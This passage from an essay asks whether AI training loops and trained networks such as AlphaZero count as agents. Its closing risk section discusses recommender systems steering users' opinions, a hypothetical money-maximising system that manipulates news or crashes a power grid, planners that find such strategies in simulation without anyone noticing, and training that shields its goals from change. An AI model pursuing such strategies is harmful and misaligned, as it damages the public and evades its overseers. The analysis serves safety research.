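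Orseau and colleagues apply the same idea informally to the original AlphaGo's policy network, playing without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a good deal. Adding search would strengthen the case for the second description only by improving the moves.

On this test, the update rule is better described as a device and the network it trained as an agent, the reverse of what Kenton and colleagues conclude. REINFORCE fits on one line and, given the weights and the games, predicts the next weights exactly. Describing the rule as wanting more reward predicts only the rough direction of the change. This classification depends partly on how one measures simplicity, because a program that repeated all of AlphaGo's training would also be a fairly short description of its network,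 though extremely slow to run. Orseau and colleagues discuss measures that take computing time into account.

Kenton and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. The rock in the pipe behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to reduce the flow. The approach also doesn't work well for a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision, since describing the decision by a goal is never shorter than writing "yes".

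### Search inside a controller

Demski's LessWrong essay on selection and control is about optimisation more than agency, but it is useful for describing loops inside loops. A selection process can try many options and get a score for each, and only its final choice has to be good. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, and every decision it makes affects both the outcome and the options it has next.

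In a match, AlphaZero is a controller, because it can't take back a move. It contains a selection process, the tree search, which can try thousands of moves without playing them. Demski writes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put search inside it. He finds such a controller clearly "agent-like", but thinks things become agent-like at some earlier point. AlphaZero's training is also mostly selection, because the engineers want a good final network and don't mind how many games it loses during training.

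A search can in turn contain a controller. If each trial takes a lot of computing time, the search has to choose carefully what to try next, and it can't get back the time spent on a bad choice. Demski points out that some algorithms build a model of the space they are searching, including which options are likely to score well, and that a search could plan its next trial by searching this model. The planner that looked ahead along the Rosenbrock valley worked roughly this way. The self-editing models do something similar when they reason about which weights to change before testing the change.

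*Feedback is central to agency* uses a self-driving car to illustrate a problem for this kind of planner. The car simulates the road ahead to choose what to do, but its choice affects how other drivers act, so the result of the simulation changes what it was simulating. A training process that predicted its own future updates would also have to predict how it would use its later predictions. LOLA avoids this by looking only one update ahead and treating the opponent as an ordinary learner.

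### Testing actions in an inner model

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures by how they find good behaviour. Darwinian creatures are born with their behaviour, and natural selection removes those that behave badly. Skinnerian creatures try things and repeat whatever works. Popperian creatures first try out actions in an inner model, so a bad action can fail there without killing them. Gregorian creatures also think with tools they get from their culture, especially words.

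A program that learns by REINFORCE is Skinnerian, and AlphaZero is Popperian when it plays. Dreamer falls between the two, because it learns by trial and error inside a world model but doesn't consult that model when it acts. A language model that works through a problem in words resembles a Gregorian creature. These comparisons apply to the player or the language model, not to the process that trains it. AlphaZero's training process would be Popperian only if it tested changes to the weights before making them, as Zhang and Li's method does.

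*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require actions that are based on beliefs and desires, follow from a model of the world, and have causes that an observer can trace. Search matters a great deal under these definitions, because AlphaZero's tree search models the outcomes of alternative moves, whereas REINFORCE doesn't model alternatives. But AlphaZero's training process doesn't qualify as an agent, because its own actions are updates and it doesn't model their outcomes.

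Research on animals gives some support to such definitions. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* raises the possibility that goal-directed behaviour is simply model-based reinforcement learning, an idea prompted by a passage in Sutton and Barto's textbook about rats that learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, experimenters then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets. Back at the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those rats pressed less than the others. They had never pressed the lever and then felt ill, so they must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned separately about the pellets. A planner could press less as soon as its model gave the pellets a low value, whereas a policy trained only with REINFORCE would keep pressing until new results changed its weights.

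### Where to draw the boundary

Several of these answers depend on what one chooses to call the system or an action. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these four conditions first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

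Adaptation is the clearest example of a criterion that is open to interpretation. A chess policy adapts constantly if adapting means playing different moves in different positions, but never adapts if it means changing its move probabilities for the same position. Goals are also open to interpretation, since a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal. Kenton and colleagues accept a version of this point, because what their method identifies as a decision depends on which variables the researcher includes.

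How AlphaZero is classified depends heavily on what we count as part of the system. The network alone recognises good moves, and adding the search lets it plan them. The whole training loop gets better at both over time. If we include DeepMind's engineers, the system also looks ahead to how updates will change the network, because they added noise to the search expecting it to help the network learn.

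Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, although they also suggest that some frames may be more useful than others for explaining and predicting a system. Leaving training out makes sense when asking whether AlphaZero can cope with a rule change in the middle of a match, but not when asking how next month's version will play. Wherever the boundary is drawn, no part of AlphaZero's software predicts what an update will do.

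### Rejecting a reward

Constitutivists, who derive the standards for action from what it is to be an agent, often require much more. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that a person who feels an impulse can step back and ask whether it is a good reason to act. People act as agents when they endorse or reject their impulses in this way. (She thinks other animals act too, but on instincts they can't question.) By this standard, a training loop would need to be able to consider its reward and reject it.

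Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* gives a reason to think that reinforcement learning can't do this. Suppose an agent's reward function values cheese above grapes. If the agent knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will go for the cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. Adding a higher-order reward that chooses between reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to supply that reward too. Telling the agent to do "whatever morality requires" doesn't help either, because its designers could equally have told it to do whatever served its selfish interests.

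The loops in the table fit this description. AlphaZero can't decide to prefer a draw to a win. SEAL's model selects what it trains on but not the questions it is tested on. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the model can withdraw an edit to its own weights, but the edit is only a means of scoring well on mathematics problems, and the score remains the standard. Even if R1-Zero wrote in a trace that a question was pointless, the update would still depend on whether its final answer was right. An AI agent that works on training code comes closest to an exception, since it could propose a different reward for the next model. But it would judge that reward by the standards its own training gave it, which is the regress that Sripada describes.

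Sripada's argument is stronger for the training process than for the trained network. As Turner argued, a network may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. Such a network could knowingly choose grapes without making a mistake by its own standards. It would have departed from its reward without having considered and rejected it, so it still wouldn't meet Korsgaard's condition.

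People might not meet the condition either. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think human decision-making is a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward function that evolution supplied. Sripada treats this as an open empirical question and concludes that, if they are right, people aren't truly morally responsible for what they do.

### What the classification changes for risk

Calling the training process an agent can help researchers notice influence they would otherwise miss. Recommendation systems may push users towards extreme views because such users are easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers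 fit it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model, and training adapts the policy to match. The system then influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way, which researchers wouldn't discover by examining only the frozen policy.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) warns against the opposite mistake of treating every reinforcement learning system as an agent that seeks reward. He separates the roles of the developers, the training system and the trained agent. The training system runs copies of the agent, records the results and updates the policy. The copies receive the rewards, while the training system uses computing resources to run them. The rewards also aren't a valuable resource that the system accumulates. When DeepMind trained one program on many Atari games, for example,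 it had to keep rescaling the scores because points in different games weren't comparable.

AlphaZero is evidence for Drexler's view on this. Its training adds random noise to its search and uses 5,000 chips to play games whose results matter only as data, which a system trying to win as many training games as possible would not do. This is compatible with what Kenton and colleagues say about the training process, because a process can adapt to consequences without trying to collect reward. The levels are less clearly separate in AlphaProof's test-time training, where the system updates its network to prove one theorem. Drexler also notes that developers can merge the levels.

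He also doesn't think the separation makes such systems safe. His example is a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet against a company's shares and then make them fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

A planner in the training loop makes this kind of outcome easier to reach. Suppose the strategy takes two unusual steps, and the current policy takes each of them once in a thousand opportunities. A system that learned only from real attempts would complete the strategy about once in a million tries, and somebody might well notice the failures. A planner with a good enough model can try both steps in simulation without hurting anyone or raising an alarm. If the model predicts a large profit, the search selects the strategy and the network learns to reproduce it, possibly before anyone has seen it happen.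 None of this requires the system to endorse its reward or meet any other definition of agency.

The argument depends on the model being right about the strategy. Policies trained in a learned model have often found tricks that fail in reality, and a plan to crash a power grid might well be one of them. If the simulator is accurate, developers can't count on such a plan failing. But they can inspect a simulated strategy before anyone carries it out, which fits Drexler's hope that separate levels will provide points of control. Inspection is easier with a tree search, which leaves a record of the moves it evaluated, than with a policy like Dreamer's, which has already learned from the simulated results by the time it acts.

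The contents of the model also matter. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that even the goal of playing the best possible chess could be served by turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. AlphaZero's search could never find this plan, because its model contains a chessboard but no computers. A language model that reasons about a business or a computer network doesn't have this limit. Drexler answers that most useful tasks are limited in scope and time, so acquiring resources or preserving oneself would waste effort. That is reasonable for translating a sentence, but it doesn't cover his own example of a system that maximises the flow of money.

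One risk does depend on lookahead over updates. Drexler lists keeping a goal unchanged among the subgoals that could serve almost any long-term goal. A training process that pursued this subgoal through its choice of updates would have to predict which updates would change what the network pursues, and avoid them. AlphaZero's training can't do this, however deeply it searches over game moves. A model that tests and withdraws edits to its own weights has some of the necessary abilities, but in experiments so far it has used them only to score better on mathematics problems, one edit at a time.
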